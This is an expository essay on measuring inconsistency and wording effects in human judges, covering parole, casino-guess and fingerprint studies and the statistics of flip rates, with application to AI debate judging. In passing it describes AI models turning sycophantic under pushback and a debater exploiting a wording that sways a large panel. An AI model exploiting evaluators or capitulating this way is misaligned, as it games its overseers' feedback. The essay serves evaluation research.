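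The model gives all experts the same probability on a given case, so it allows no lasting differences between them. Litvinova and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is unlikely to be true, but argue that their predictions don't depend on it. The mammogram data are also limited because every image the radiologists saw twice came from a woman without cancer. On the spine images, the physicians' typical accuracy rose from 86 to 91 percent between the two sessions. Random draws can't easily explain this shift toward correct answers.

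When a doctor gave two conflicting diagnoses, choosing the more confident one beat choosing at random in both datasets. The model predicts that this rule will backfire on wicked cases, but on those cases the rule did about as well as keeping the first diagnosis. An experimenter could identify which verdicts are likely to change by asking debate judges how confident they are. Their confidence would be a much poorer guide to who is right, since judges can be sure of a wrong answer that most of them share.

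### Hunger, fatigue and the previous case

In the self-consistency model, nothing carries over from one verdict to the next. But a judge's fatigue could bias a whole afternoon's verdicts in the same direction.

The best-known evidence comes from Israeli parole hearings. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) analyzed 1,112 rulings by eight judges, mostly on parole requests. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. At the start of a session, judges ruled in the prisoner's favor about 65 percent of the time. The rate fell almost to zero by the end, then returned to about 65 percent after the break. Danziger and colleagues speculated that making repeated decisions tires judges, and that tired judges take the easy option of leaving things as they are.

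The parole study by Danziger and colleagues compares rulings on different prisoners, not two rulings on the same prisoner, so it shows occasion noise only if the late cases were as strong as the early ones. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard doubted that they were. People involved in the hearings told them that prisoners without lawyers, who are less likely to get parole at any hour, usually went last in a session. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline in parole approvals remained after they controlled for lawyers, but according to *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016), they did not report whether it was as large as before.

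Glöckner showed that much of the pattern could arise without any biased rulings. Favorable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavorable ones 5.2. Suppose a judge won't start a case that looks long enough to delay her lunch. In Glöckner's simulation, when five minutes remain, only 12 percent of the cases that deserve a favorable ruling are short enough to fit, compared with 46 percent of the others. If 36 percent of all cases deserve a favorable ruling, only about 13 percent of the cases that fit do. The long case she puts off then opens the next session, which raises the rate of favorable rulings at the start of that session.

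This explanation has gaps too. The simulated rate started at about 45 percent, not 65. The judge also has to guess how long the next case will take, although Danziger and colleagues wrote that judges knew nothing about it in advance. When Glöckner removed this foresight, a drop of only about 15 percentage points remained. It arose because Danziger and colleagues had left out the last 5 percent of cases in each session, which in the simulation were more often long, favorable ones. Glöckner concluded that the original study overestimated the effect, but did not conclude that it was zero.

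Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, studied the same parole setting with new data. In 804 rulings, the share of prisoners granted parole fell from 60 percent to around 30 percent as the judge got further from a break. This time the researchers included the cases at the ends of sessions. Lawyers did not account for the decline, and there was little sign that judges were aiming for a particular session length. Two of the four researchers had worked on the original study, and nobody has repeated the analysis with another country's parole boards. Still, a real effect looks more likely now than it did in 2016, at perhaps half the size first reported.

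If the effect is real, the variation in these parole rulings leans in one direction and is not independent from case to case. Debate judges might also tire, but a debate has no default ruling like denying parole, so it isn't obvious which side would benefit.

The previous case can also affect a verdict. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) found that people tend to decide the opposite way from their last decision. American asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant if they had approved the previous one, which implies that the order of cases reversed about 2 percent of decisions. Baseball umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a pitch a strike if they had just called one, even for pitches in the same location. The effect more than doubled for pitches near the edge of the strike zone, where the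 right call is less obvious.

The third group, loan officers in India, reviewed old applications in random order for an experiment. Order reversed up to 9 percent of decisions among officers who earned a flat fee and had moderate approval rates. The effect was weaker among officers with stronger rewards for accuracy.

Chen and colleagues think the most likely cause is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that streaks happen less often than they do by chance. A judge who has just approved a strong application expects the next one to be weaker. But the researchers can't rule out that an average application looks worse after a good one. Quotas explain the pattern less well, since none of the three groups had any, and the latest decision mattered even when the overall share of recent approvals was the same.

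Meier and colleagues observed the opposite in parole judges: a judge who had just granted parole was more likely to grant it again. The effect of the previous case therefore has no consistent direction, and in the asylum and baseball data it is small compared with a repeat flip rate of 20 to 30 percent.

Averaging doesn't remove even a small bias, though, if every judge shares it. Suppose all the judges read the debates in the same order, and the vacation debate comes right after an easy win for side A. If people lean against their last verdict, every judge will be slightly less inclined to pick A in the vacation debate. Giving each judge a different random order turns this shared bias into random variation, which averaging can reduce.

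### Raters under strain

Randomizing the order won't help if judges share their working conditions. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue that shared conditions could distort the human ratings that developers use to train AI systems. Many raters work for the same few contractors, on similar schedules and with similar material, some of it about abuse or self-harm. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under sustained stress may come to favor answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. An AI system trained on their ratings would then learn to write such answers.

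Suppose a fraction f of the ratings come from raters in this state, and the state raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ. The overall chance then rises by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, the rise is 3 percentage points, which would turn an even split into 53 to 47. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions doesn't shrink this shift, even if every rater works independently.

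All of this is a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk collected no data from raters, and their values for f and δ are illustrations. The strain they describe is documented mainly among content moderators, and there is little direct evidence about people who compare AI answers. Their planned pilot study would measure the emotional style of three versions of one AI model, which, as they acknowledge, can't show whether raters' stress caused any difference. A more direct test would check whether raters choose validating answers more often as their exposure to distressing material builds up, but that requires companies' private records. (Ghafouri and colleagues' finding that inconsistent raters were more lenient doesn't fill the gap, because it compares different people, not the same people in different states.)

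### How much an average removes

Shared conditions also make an average less precise. Take n judgments, each with variance s², and suppose that any two of them have correlation r. The variance of their sum is made up of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by n² gives

variance of the average = s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

Ten independent judgments have r = 0, so averaging them cuts the variance to a tenth. If r = 0.3, the result is

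s²(0.3 + 0.7/10) = 0.37s².

Averaging ten such judges reduces the variance only as much as averaging 1/0.37, or about 2.7, independent ones. A hundred judges reduce the variance to 0.307s², and no number of judges can get it below 0.3s², because averaging reduces the variation specific to each judge but not the variation they share.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the same calculation in a form that survey researchers use. Correlation inflates the variance of an average by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r, where n is the group size and r is the correlation within each group. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and r is 0.1, the factor is 20.9, and their average is about as precise as one from 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured the correlation among people who rate AI answers, so the real loss of precision could be much smaller or larger.

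The formula describes scatter around a long-run average. It leaves out any bias that is the same on every occasion, like the 3 points in the example of stressed raters, because that bias moves the average itself.

### Asking one person again

One person's repeated judgments are usually highly correlated, because the person brings the same knowledge and misconceptions to each. In 2008 the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested whether averaging them still improves accuracy. They asked people trivia questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States (30.5), and then unexpectedly asked them to guess again. The study had 428 participants, according to Scientific American's *Are Three Guesses Better Than One?* The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than a single guess. The benefit was larger for a group that made the second guess three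 weeks later, presumably because they had forgotten the first and drew on different knowledge.

A second person's guess helps much more than another guess from the same person. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, studied competitions at Dutch casinos in which visitors guessed how many small objects were in a giant champagne glass. Visitors made nearly 1.2 million guesses over three years, and many entered more than once. Averaging many guesses by one person was barely better than averaging one guess each from two people.

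To explain this, van Dolder and van den Assem divide the error in each guess into three parts:

error = bias shared by everyone + the person's own bias + random noise.

Averaging one person's repeated answers reduces only the noise. Averaging answers from different people also reduces personal bias, but neither method reduces shared bias. After adjusting for people getting better at the task, van Dolder and van den Assem estimated that personal bias had about twice the variance of noise. If noise has variance 1 and personal bias has variance 2, a single guess has variance 3, and averaging endless guesses from one person reduces it to 2, the same reduction as averaging single guesses from 1.5 people.

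Waiting makes repeated guesses more useful. The correlation between a person's first two guesses was above 0.8 when they made both at once and about 0.5 when several weeks passed between them. But people chose when to guess again, so those who waited may have differed in other ways.

Noise probably makes up more of the variation in verdicts than in these guesses. By the casino estimates, the squared difference between two guesses from one person is about a third of that between guesses from two people. In the text-labelling experiments of Abercrombie and colleagues, people disagreed with themselves more than 70 percent as often as with each other. If debate judges are like those annotators, averaging one judge's rereadings would remove most of the variation that a larger panel would, but the result would still reflect only that judge's leaning.

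The 2015 competition shows that averaging even a very large number of guesses doesn't remove a shared tendency to overestimate. The glass held 22,186 casino chips, but the geometric mean of the 407,622 guesses was 41,278. The geometric mean is a kind of average that suits such guesses because a few enormous ones don't dominate it.

### A wording that pushes every judge the same way

A rewording can affect debate judges the way the champagne glass affected the casino visitors. Suppose each judge picks side A with probability 0.54 after reading the original debate and 0.46 after reading a reworded one. The judges decide independently, and the majority wins.

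| Judges on the panel | A wins with the original text | A wins with the reworded text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 46% |
| 101 | 79% | 21% |
| 1,001 | 99% | 1% |

Adding judges averages out the noise in the panel's verdict, but the wording effect on each judge stays at 8 points. Noise makes this effect hard to detect with one judge, while in a panel of 1,001 the wording almost always determines who wins.

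This is a reason for experimenters to use many judges, because even a small directional effect will eventually stand out from the noise. But it is dangerous for a developer who trains debaters on a panel's majority verdicts, because a debater that discovers the second wording gains little with one judge but wins almost every time with a thousand.

A rewording can also push judges in opposite directions. If "For a fee, the passport office will finish in fourteen days" makes thrifty judges switch to Alaska and an equal number of anxious judges switch to Bali because they now think it's possible, the share of verdicts for each side stays the same.

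## How to subtract ordinary inconsistency from the effect of rewording

Rewordings that push judges in opposite directions leave the totals unchanged but still raise the excess flip rate. Measuring that rate requires a repeat arm, in which judges see the identical text a second time.

### What is left after the subtraction

Take one judge and one debate. She picks side A with probability p when she reads the original text and with probability q when she reads the reworded one. If her readings are independent, her verdicts on the two texts differ with probability

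reworded flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq.

Two readings of the original text give different verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p), and two readings of the reworded text with probability 2q(1 − q). The average of these two repeat flip rates is

average repeat flip rate = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) = p + q − p² − q².

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

excess flip rate = p² + q² − 2pq = (p − q)².

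The excess flip rate is therefore the square of the change in the judge's verdict probability. In *Assessing Observer Agreement for Categorical Observations*, Gao (2010) gives the formulas for all three flip rates, for two medical observers rather than two wordings. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) state the result of the subtraction for AI judges.

Suppose a judge gives a particular verdict with probability p = 0.7 on the original text and q = 0.6 on the reworded one. The flip rate between the two texts is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 46 percent. The flip rate when the judge sees the same text twice is 42 percent for the original and 48 percent for the reworded version, which average 45 percent. Ordinary inconsistency therefore accounts for 45 of the 46 percentage points, and the rewording adds 1 point, which equals (0.7 − 0.6)².

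It is so small because the rewording prevents some flips while causing others. When 100 such judges read the original text twice, 21 go from A to B and 21 go from B to A. When they read the original and then the reworded text, 28 go from A to B and 18 go from B to A.

A rewording can matter even when its excess flip rate is tiny. In the earlier panel of 1,001 judges, the rewording that almost always decided the winner shifted each judge by 8 percentage points, so its excess flip rate is only 0.08², or 0.64 percentage points.

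### Repeating both wordings

Repeating only one of the two texts saves money but can give the wrong excess. In the example, the true excess is 1 point. An experimenter who repeated only the original text would subtract 42 from 46 and report 4 points. If she repeated only the reworded text, she would subtract 48 and report −2 points, as if rewording made people more consistent.

If a judge gives a particular verdict with probability p on the original text and q on the reworded text, subtracting only the original's repeat flip rate from the flip rate between the two versions leaves (p − q)(2p − 1). This is positive if the rewording moves a judge from a clear preference toward even odds, and negative if it makes a mild preference stronger. The result reflects how torn the judges were more than how far the rewording moved them.

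Gao averages the two observers' repeat rates when neither observer is more trustworthy, and uses only one observer's rate when that observer is an established reference. Neither wording of a debate is an established reference, so averaging the repeat rates for the two wordings is the right choice.

Gao divides the average repeat flip rate by the flip rate between observers, whereas the excess flip rate subtracts one from the other. Gao's ratio is 1 when swapping observers makes no difference, and Gao regards 0.8 as the minimum for acceptable agreement. That standard would be too lenient for rewording. If a new wording lowers a judge's chance of picking side A from two in three to one in three, the repeat flip rate is 4/9 for both texts and the reworded flip rate is 5/9. The ratio is then 0.8, so a rewording that reverses which side usually wins would pass.

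If every judge reads each text twice, the experimenter can compare each reading of one text with each reading of the other, which makes four pairs. The table shows three possible judges.

| Original text | Reworded text | Mismatches across texts | Average mismatch between repeats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | B, B | 4 of 4 | 0 | +1 |
| A, A | A, B | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B | A, B | 2 of 4 | 1 | −0.5 |

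One judge's difference can be negative, though a square can't be. Only the average over many judges estimates the excess flip rate.

The arms must also match in everything except wording, including the mix of judges and debates and the gap between readings. If the experimenter repeats the original text after an hour but shows the reworded one after a month, she will mistake changes of mind over the month for an effect of the wording. Even with equal gaps, judges may remember an identical text more readily than a reworded one, which would lower the repeat flip rate and inflate the excess.

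### Which control answers which question

An identical repeat tests whether wording matters at all. To show that a particular feature of the wording matters, such as a confident tone, an experimenter also needs rewordings that leave that feature unchanged.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in medical exam questions, and an AI model changed 14.9 percent of its answers. The model also changed 14.1 percent of its answers when they only paraphrased a sentence, so the first figure alone doesn't show that it is sensitive to gender.

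In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues altered patients' gender or writing style and had models decide whether the patients needed care. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the models' answers changed more than they did when the same prompt was repeated. Twelve of those 14 effects were no longer significant when the researchers compared them with paraphrases that changed a similar share of the text. The share had to be similar because paraphrases that changed more of the text caused more flips. On whether patients could manage at home, the flip rate rose from 6 percent when 5 percent of the text changed to 14 percent when 60 percent did.

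Paraphrases can change the meaning too, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a paraphrase that makes a patient sound less reliable might justify a different answer. Using it as a control would then hide some of the effect under study.

### Why flips are poor at detecting small effects

Suppose a rewording raises the share of verdicts for side A from 50 to 60 percent. The experimenter wants an 80 percent chance of detecting this, which statisticians call 80 percent power, and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if there is no effect. She shows each wording to a separate group of judges and compares the two shares. The number of judges she needs in each group is about

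n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²,

where the chosen power and false-alarm risk determine the 7.85. This gives 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01 = 385, or about 390 with a more exact formula.

Now suppose she tries to detect the same effect from the excess flip rate, and all the judges have the same verdict probabilities. The reworded flip rate is 50 percent and the average repeat flip rate is 49 percent. With those rates, the formula gives roughly 39,000 pairs of verdicts in each arm. She would need about 157,000 verdicts in total, compared with 780 for the directional shift.

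The gap widens as the shift gets smaller. Detecting a shift half as large takes about 4 times the sample. But halving the shift cuts the excess flip rate to a quarter, so detecting the excess takes about 16 times the sample.

| Share of verdicts for A | Judges per wording, to detect the shift | Excess flip rate | Pairs per arm, to detect the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 80% | 39 | 9 points | 480 |
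| 50% to 60% | 390 | 1 point | 39,000 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,600 | 0.25 points | 630,000 |

Having every judge read both texts twice makes better use of each verdict. For the shift from 50 to 60 percent, this design needs about 15,000 judges and 60,000 verdicts, which is still impractical.

An experimenter who has already collected pairs of verdicts can recover the directional shift by separating the flips by direction. In the first example, 28 judges in 100 went from A to B and 18 went from B to A. The difference is the 10-point fall in side A's share. This can take fewer judges than comparing separate groups, because judges with firm preferences add little noise. If the repeat flip rate is 25 percent and every judge's verdict probability shifts by 10 points in the same direction, about 200 judges who read both wordings are enough to detect the shift. (Half of them should read the reworded text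 first, so that the order of reading doesn't pass for an effect of wording.)

The direction of the flips matters even more when one side is right. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) studies AI models that change their answers when a user pushes back, and points out that a single flip rate doesn't distinguish self-corrections from capitulations. In the debate above, the rewording moved 28 judges from side A to side B and 18 the other way. Those 46 flips made the verdicts less accurate overall if side A is right, but more accurate if side B is right.

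Yang and colleagues found a clear directional effect that barely showed in the flip rate. They gave the AI model Qwen3-32B 4,472 short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing the gendered words flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. They also measured the strength of the model's preference as the logarithm of the odds it gave to "professor" over "nurse." Making the person a woman lowered the log odds by about 0.5. Because the log odds typically varied by 15 to 20 from one biography to another, a change of 0.5 rarely flipped the answer. Both effects were statistically significant, but a reader who saw only the flip rate might have concluded that the model was nearly unbiased.

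Nobody can read a human judge's verdict probability in this way, but an experimenter can ask judges how likely they think it is that side A is right, on a scale from 0 to 100, and compare the average answers under the two wordings. A judge whose answer moves from 90 to 70 affects the comparison even though her verdict stays the same.

### Shifts that cancel out

The excess flip rate can reveal effects that the directional shift misses, because it squares the change in each debate, so increases and decreases don't cancel. Suppose a rewording raises the probability of a verdict for side A from 0.5 to 0.7 in half the debates and lowers it from 0.5 to 0.3 in the other half. Side A's overall share stays at 50 percent, so there is no directional shift to detect, however many judges take part. The excess flip rate is 0.2², or 4 percentage points, which an experimenter could detect with about 2,400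 pairs in each arm.

When shifts vary between judges or debates, the excess flip rate is the average of their squares, which splits into two parts:

excess flip rate = (average shift)² + variance of the shifts.

Suppose an experimenter measures an average shift of 10 points and an excess flip rate of 5 points. The average shift accounts for 0.1² = 0.01 of the 0.05 excess. The remaining 0.04 is the variance of the shifts, so their standard deviation is 20 points. Some judges must therefore have moved much more than 10 points. For example, one judge in five may have moved by 50 points while the rest did not move, or some judges may have moved in the opposite direction.

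If rewording shifts verdicts in opposite directions on different debates, so that the shifts cancel, the experimenter can have many judges read each debate and calculate a separate shift for each one. This is easier than collecting repeated verdicts from the same judges, but it won't work if thrifty and anxious judges move in opposite directions on the same debate. She then needs repeated verdicts, unless she can guess which characteristic divides the judges.

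The way she counts verdicts may also cause the cancellation. If she rewords side A's argument in half the debates and side B's in the other half, and the new wording is always more persuasive, side A will gain verdicts in the first half and lose them in the second. These changes can cancel out if she counts verdicts for side A, so she should count verdicts for the side whose argument she reworded.

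The subtraction also works for ratings. Rizzo and Székely's *Energy distance* describes a general measure of the distance between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. For yes-or-no verdicts, this distance is twice the excess flip rate. For ratings, the experimenter averages the gap between a judge's ratings of the two wordings, then subtracts the average gap between her ratings of identical texts.

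Suppose a judge is equally likely to rate the original debate 40 or 60, and equally likely to rate the reworded one 20 or 80. Her average is 50 for both versions, and she favors each side equally often, so the directional shift and the excess flip rate are both zero. But her ratings of the two versions differ by 30 points on average, while her repeated ratings of the same version differ by only 20 (10 for the original and 30 for the reworded one). The extra 10 points are the effect of the rewording, which made her judgments more extreme.

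### A settled verdict with occasional slips

So far, a judge could have any verdict probability, and a rewording could change it by any amount. Psychologists who study choice often use a stricter account, a true-and-error model, in which each person has a definite preference at any given time but sometimes gives the wrong response by accident. *Individual true and error model* traces the approach to work by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic in 1971 and lets each choice have its own error probability, between 0 and 0.5.

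The psychologist Michael Birnbaum has developed these models to test whether people's preferences are coherent. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A violates transitivity, but she might have slipped on one of the three choices. To separate real violations from slips, Birnbaum had 220 people judge each choice four times in *Dominance and transitivity*, and found a rate of real violations of about 3 percent.

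The same reasoning applies to reworded debates. Suppose each judge has a true verdict on each text and gives the opposite one with probability e. If she reads the same text twice, her two verdicts differ when she slips exactly once, so the repeat flip rate is

r = 2e(1 − e).

Now suppose the rewording changes the true verdict of a share t of the judges. The others will still flip at the rate r. Those whose true verdict has changed will give different verdicts unless they slip exactly once, so they flip at the rate 1 − r. The reworded flip rate is

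c = (1 − t)r + t(1 − r) = r + t(1 − 2r),

and solving for t gives

t = (c − r) / (1 − 2r).

If r = 0.20 and c = 0.26, then t = 0.06 / 0.60 = 0.10, so the rewording truly changed 10 percent of verdicts. Among 1,000 judges, 100 have a new true verdict. Of these, 80 flip, and a single slip hides the change in the other 20. Another 180 of the remaining 900 judges flip because of a slip. That makes 260 flips, of which fewer than a third reflect a real change.

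Simple subtraction gives 6 percent, which underestimates true changes because some of the judges who truly changed would have flipped anyway. The division corrects for this but also magnifies errors. With a repeat flip rate of 20 percent, an error of 1 point in c − r becomes 1.7 points in t. At 30 percent it becomes 2.5 points, and at 45 percent it becomes 10.

On the earlier account, the excess flip rate of 0.06 is the average squared shift in verdict probability, so the typical shift is √0.06, or about 25 percentage points. The same data could therefore mean that the rewording reversed the opinions of one judge in ten and left the rest unchanged, or that it moved every judge's probability by about 25 points.

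Both accounts are consistent with the identity for the excess flip rate. With r = 0.20, the slip probability is about 11 percent, so a judge whose true verdict is A picks A 89 percent of the time. If her true verdict changes to B, she picks A 11 percent of the time, a shift of about 77 percentage points. If one judge in ten shifts this far, the average squared shift is 0.1 × 0.77² = 0.06.

### What each model assumes

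The identity assumes that readings are independent and that a judge's verdict probability for a given text stays the same throughout the experiment. It applies whatever makes her verdicts vary, whether that is carelessness or thinking of different reasons each time.

The slip model also assumes that each judge has a true verdict on each text and keeps it for the whole experiment. In the simple form above, the slip probability must be the same for every judge, debate and wording, and for both verdicts.

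*Note on Birnbaum and Wan (2020)* examines two assumptions of this kind, that people's true preferences don't change within a session and that error rates don't depend on those preferences. It reports 59 simulated data sets, each with 10,000 sessions, some of which broke the assumptions, and concludes that the analysis is robust to certain violations. But those simulations concerned tests of transitivity, and an estimate of how many verdicts a rewording changed may be less robust.

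For example, suppose half the debates are easy, with a repeat flip rate of 5 percent, and half are hard, with a rate of 35 percent, so the average is 20 percent, as before. Suppose also that the rewording changes 20 percent of true verdicts on the hard debates and none on the easy ones, or 10 percent overall. The excess flip rate is then 0.5 × 0.20 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.03, and the formula with r = 0.20 gives t = 0.03 / 0.60 = 5 percent, half the true figure. This pattern is plausible, because people who find a debate difficult may be more prone to slips and easier to sway. The experimenter can avoid the problem by estimating t separately for easy and hard debates.

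The most general version of the slip model in *Bayesian methods for analyzing true-and-error models* covers two choices, each presented twice, and has a separate slip probability for each true preference on each choice. This flexibility makes the assumptions more realistic but allows more possible explanations for the same flips.

Suppose every judge gives her preferred verdict 99 percent of the time on the original text and 74.5 percent of the time on the reworded one. The average repeat flip rate is 20 percent and the reworded flip rate is 26 percent, the same as before. Under the simple slip model, these figures would again imply that 10 percent of verdicts truly changed. Under a model with separate slip probabilities for the two texts, they could mean that no true verdict changed and the new wording only made judges slip more often. Reporting the repeat flip rate for each text would alert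 readers to this possibility, because the rates are 2 percent and 38 percent, and the simple slip model requires them to be equal.

### Telling the two models apart

Even when the two repeat flip rates are equal, further readings can distinguish a few complete reversals from many moderate shifts. Suppose half the judges give their preferred verdict 99 percent of the time on the original text and 74.5 percent of the time on the reworded one, and these percentages are swapped for the other half. No judge's preferred verdict changes, but every judge's verdict probability shifts by 24.5 percentage points. The repeat flip rate is 20 percent for both texts, just as in the simple slip model. If equal numbers of judges prefer each side, the share of verdicts for side A is the same in both cases.

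The table compares these judges with those in the slip model, in which one judge in ten has a new true verdict. A "clear reversal" means a judge mostly picks one side on the original text and mostly the other on the reworded text.

| | Every judge shifts by 24.5 points | One true verdict in ten changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat flip rate, both texts | 20% | 20% |
| Reworded flip rate | 26% | 26% |
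| Clear reversals with 4 readings of each text (at least 3 of 4 each way) | 5% | 10% |
| Clear reversals with 10 readings of each text (at least 8 of 10 each way) | 0.05% | 8% |

With four readings of each text, an experimenter would need a few hundred judges to tell 5 percent from 10 percent reliably. Ten readings of each would require far fewer judges, but any judge would remember a debate after reading it twenty times. Short arguments hidden among many others suit this kind of test better than full debates.

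Repeated readings can also show that both models are wrong. Suppose a judge reads a debate twice in each of ten sessions. She picks A both times in the first six sessions and B both times in the last four. She picks A 60 percent of the time overall, so if her readings were independent with a constant probability of picking A, she should reverse herself in about 48 percent of sessions, but she never does. She also doesn't have one true verdict for the whole experiment, since she seems to have changed her mind after the sixth session. Two readings, one before the change and one after, would have shown only that her verdicts differed.

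The choice of model affects what a developer should do next. If a rewording reverses the verdicts of one judge in ten, it may help to interview those judges about what they took the new text to mean, but if it moves everyone by 25 points, there is no distinct group to interview.

### Picking the best of ten wordings

The calculations so far apply to a wording that the experimenter chose before seeing any verdicts. But someone testing whether wording can sway judges might write ten versions of an argument, try them all and report the one that did best.

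Suppose the ten versions are equally persuasive and each goes to 20 different judges, who are equally likely to pick either side. By chance alone, the version that does best will win 13.4 of its 20 judges on average, or 67 percent, and the one that does worst will win 33 percent. The experimenter will see an average gap of 34 points even though the wording has no effect.

An ordinary significance test doesn't account for this search. A single version has a 2 percent chance of winning at least 15 of its 20 judges by luck, but the chance that at least one of ten versions does so is 19 percent. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. Yang and colleagues used it when they ran 12 tests at a time. With ten versions, the 5 percent threshold becomes 0.5 percent, and a version has to win at least 17 of its 20 judges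 to count as significant.

This correction guards against false alarms but leaves the 67 percent as inflated as before. To find out how persuasive the best version is, the experimenter has to test it again on new judges. If all ten versions are equally persuasive, she should expect it to win 50 percent the second time. Retesting it on the same 20 judges would not be enough, because it may have done well only because those judges already favored that side. If they never change their verdicts, it will win 67 percent again.

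The bias remains when some wordings really are better. Suppose the versions' true win rates vary around 50 percent with a standard deviation of 5 points. With 20 judges per version, chance adds a standard deviation of about 11 points, so only about a sixth of the variance in the results reflects real differences. On average, the top-scoring version will win about 69 percent in the first test and about 53 percent on a retest.

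Using more debates doesn't help either. If the experimenter tries ten equivalent wordings on each of 100 debates and averages the win rates of the 100 best versions, she will get 67 percent with a very small margin of error. She can avoid this selection bias by randomly splitting the judges of each version into two halves, choosing the best version from the verdicts of one half and measuring its win rate only in the other.

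## Studies that compare rewording with plain repetition

Few researchers have measured both the repeat flip rate and the reworded flip rate in people. The best-known attempt, a study of fingerprint examiners, varied what the examiners knew about a case rather than how it was worded.

### Fingerprints with a misleading story

In 2006 Itiel Dror and David Charlton tested whether irrelevant details about a crime change a fingerprint examiner's verdict. Charlton (2011), in *An Industrial Revolution for Fingerprint Science?*, gives the full results.

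Dror and Charlton took eight pairs of fingerprints from the past casework of each of six examiners. Years earlier, the examiner had decided that the two prints came from the same finger in four of the pairs and from different fingers in the other four, and two outside experts confirmed all these verdicts. The head of each examiner's laboratory then asked the examiner for an opinion on the prints, supposedly for an assessment project.

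Four of the eight pairs came with a misleading detail. If the examiner had originally matched the prints, the instructions might mention that the suspect was in police custody at the time of the crime. If the examiner had ruled out a match, they might mention that the suspect had confessed. The other four pairs had no such detail and served as the repeat arm.

| Original verdict | Changed, with misleading detail | Changed, without it |
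|---|---|---|
| Same finger | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Different fingers | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| All pairs | 4 of 24 (17%) | 2 of 24 (8%) |

Charlton attributes all four changes in the first column to the misleading details. But the examiners also changed two verdicts when they weren't given those details, so the best estimate is that the details account for about two of the four changes.

The sample is too small to show even that much. If the details had no effect and the six changes were spread at random among the 48 judgments, at least four would fall in the first column one time in three. The 95 percent interval for the difference of 8 percentage points runs from about −10 to 27, and it should be wider because one examiner made three of the six changes. Detecting a rise from 8 to 17 percent with 80 percent power would take about 240 judgments in each condition, ten times as many as Dror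 and Charlton had.

The direction of the changes is more suggestive, because all four examiners' changes in the first column moved away from a match, as the misleading detail encouraged. But a four-to-one split among the matched pairs would still arise by chance about one time in six, and a striking row is easy to find in a table after seeing the results.

The repeat arm was also imperfect because it used different prints from the other condition, although the researchers balanced the two sets for difficulty. Charlton adds that the repeats were not free of context, since the examiners had first judged the prints during real investigations. The repeat rates from Ulery and colleagues wouldn't be a good substitute, because their examiners judged pairs chosen to be hard and saw them again after seven months instead of years.

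Dror, Champod and colleagues (2011), in *Cognitive Issues in Fingerprint Analysis*, studied the step before comparison, in which an examiner looks for minutiae (small features of the ridges) in the print from the crime scene. Twenty examiners counted the minutiae in ten such prints, each seeing five alone and five beside a matching print from a suspect. They counted an average of 12.7 minutiae in prints seen alone and 10.1 in prints seen beside a match.

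In a separate test, ten other examiners each counted the minutiae in ten prints twice, a few months apart. They gave the same count 16 times out of 100, and their two counts differed by 2.6 on average.

The suspect's print lowered the average count by 2.6. Plain repetition also changed counts by 2.6 on average, but that figure ignores direction. Examiners counted more minutiae the second time in some prints and fewer in others, and these changes largely canceled out, so the average over all 100 pairs of counts rose only from 11.4 to 12.1. The fall caused by the suspect's print was about four times as large as this rise. The evidence is still modest (two-tailed p of about 0.04), and the effect varied from a fall of 9.3 on one print to a rise of 1.4 on another. A different count also doesn't necessarily lead to a different verdict.

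### Moral dilemmas

Framing effects, in which people judge an act differently because the same facts are described differently, are closer to the rewording of a debate. Suppose 60 percent of one group approves of an act under one description, and 40 percent of another group approves under a second. If everyone had judged both descriptions, anywhere from 20 to 100 percent could have changed their minds.

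In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) tested four types of framing effect on the same people. They concluded that their results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable. But some of those people would have reversed their judgments even if they had been asked the same question twice in the same words.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, measured how often people change their moral judgments when asked the same question again. They gave 288 people six dilemmas in which someone could cause one death to prevent five. In one, a surgeon could kill a healthy patient and give his organs to five others. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate whether the person should do it, then rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later.

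Participants changed 49 percent of their ratings the second time. Most of these changes were small, but 14 percent of all ratings crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. Another 11 percent moved onto or off the midpoint. If we count only people who took a side both times, the repeat flip rate is about 16 percent or slightly higher.

Few of the reversals seem to have been reasoned changes of mind. When 241 of these people judged the dilemmas a third time, those who had reversed a rating between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of reversing it between the second and third as people who had not. We would expect this if some people were torn over a dilemma and others were not. People who said thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their minds accounted for only 19 percent of the reversals.

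Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names between the first two rounds to make the dilemmas harder to recognize. This rewording was trivial, but it meant the repeats were not quite identical. They had no second condition that changed the descriptions more substantially.

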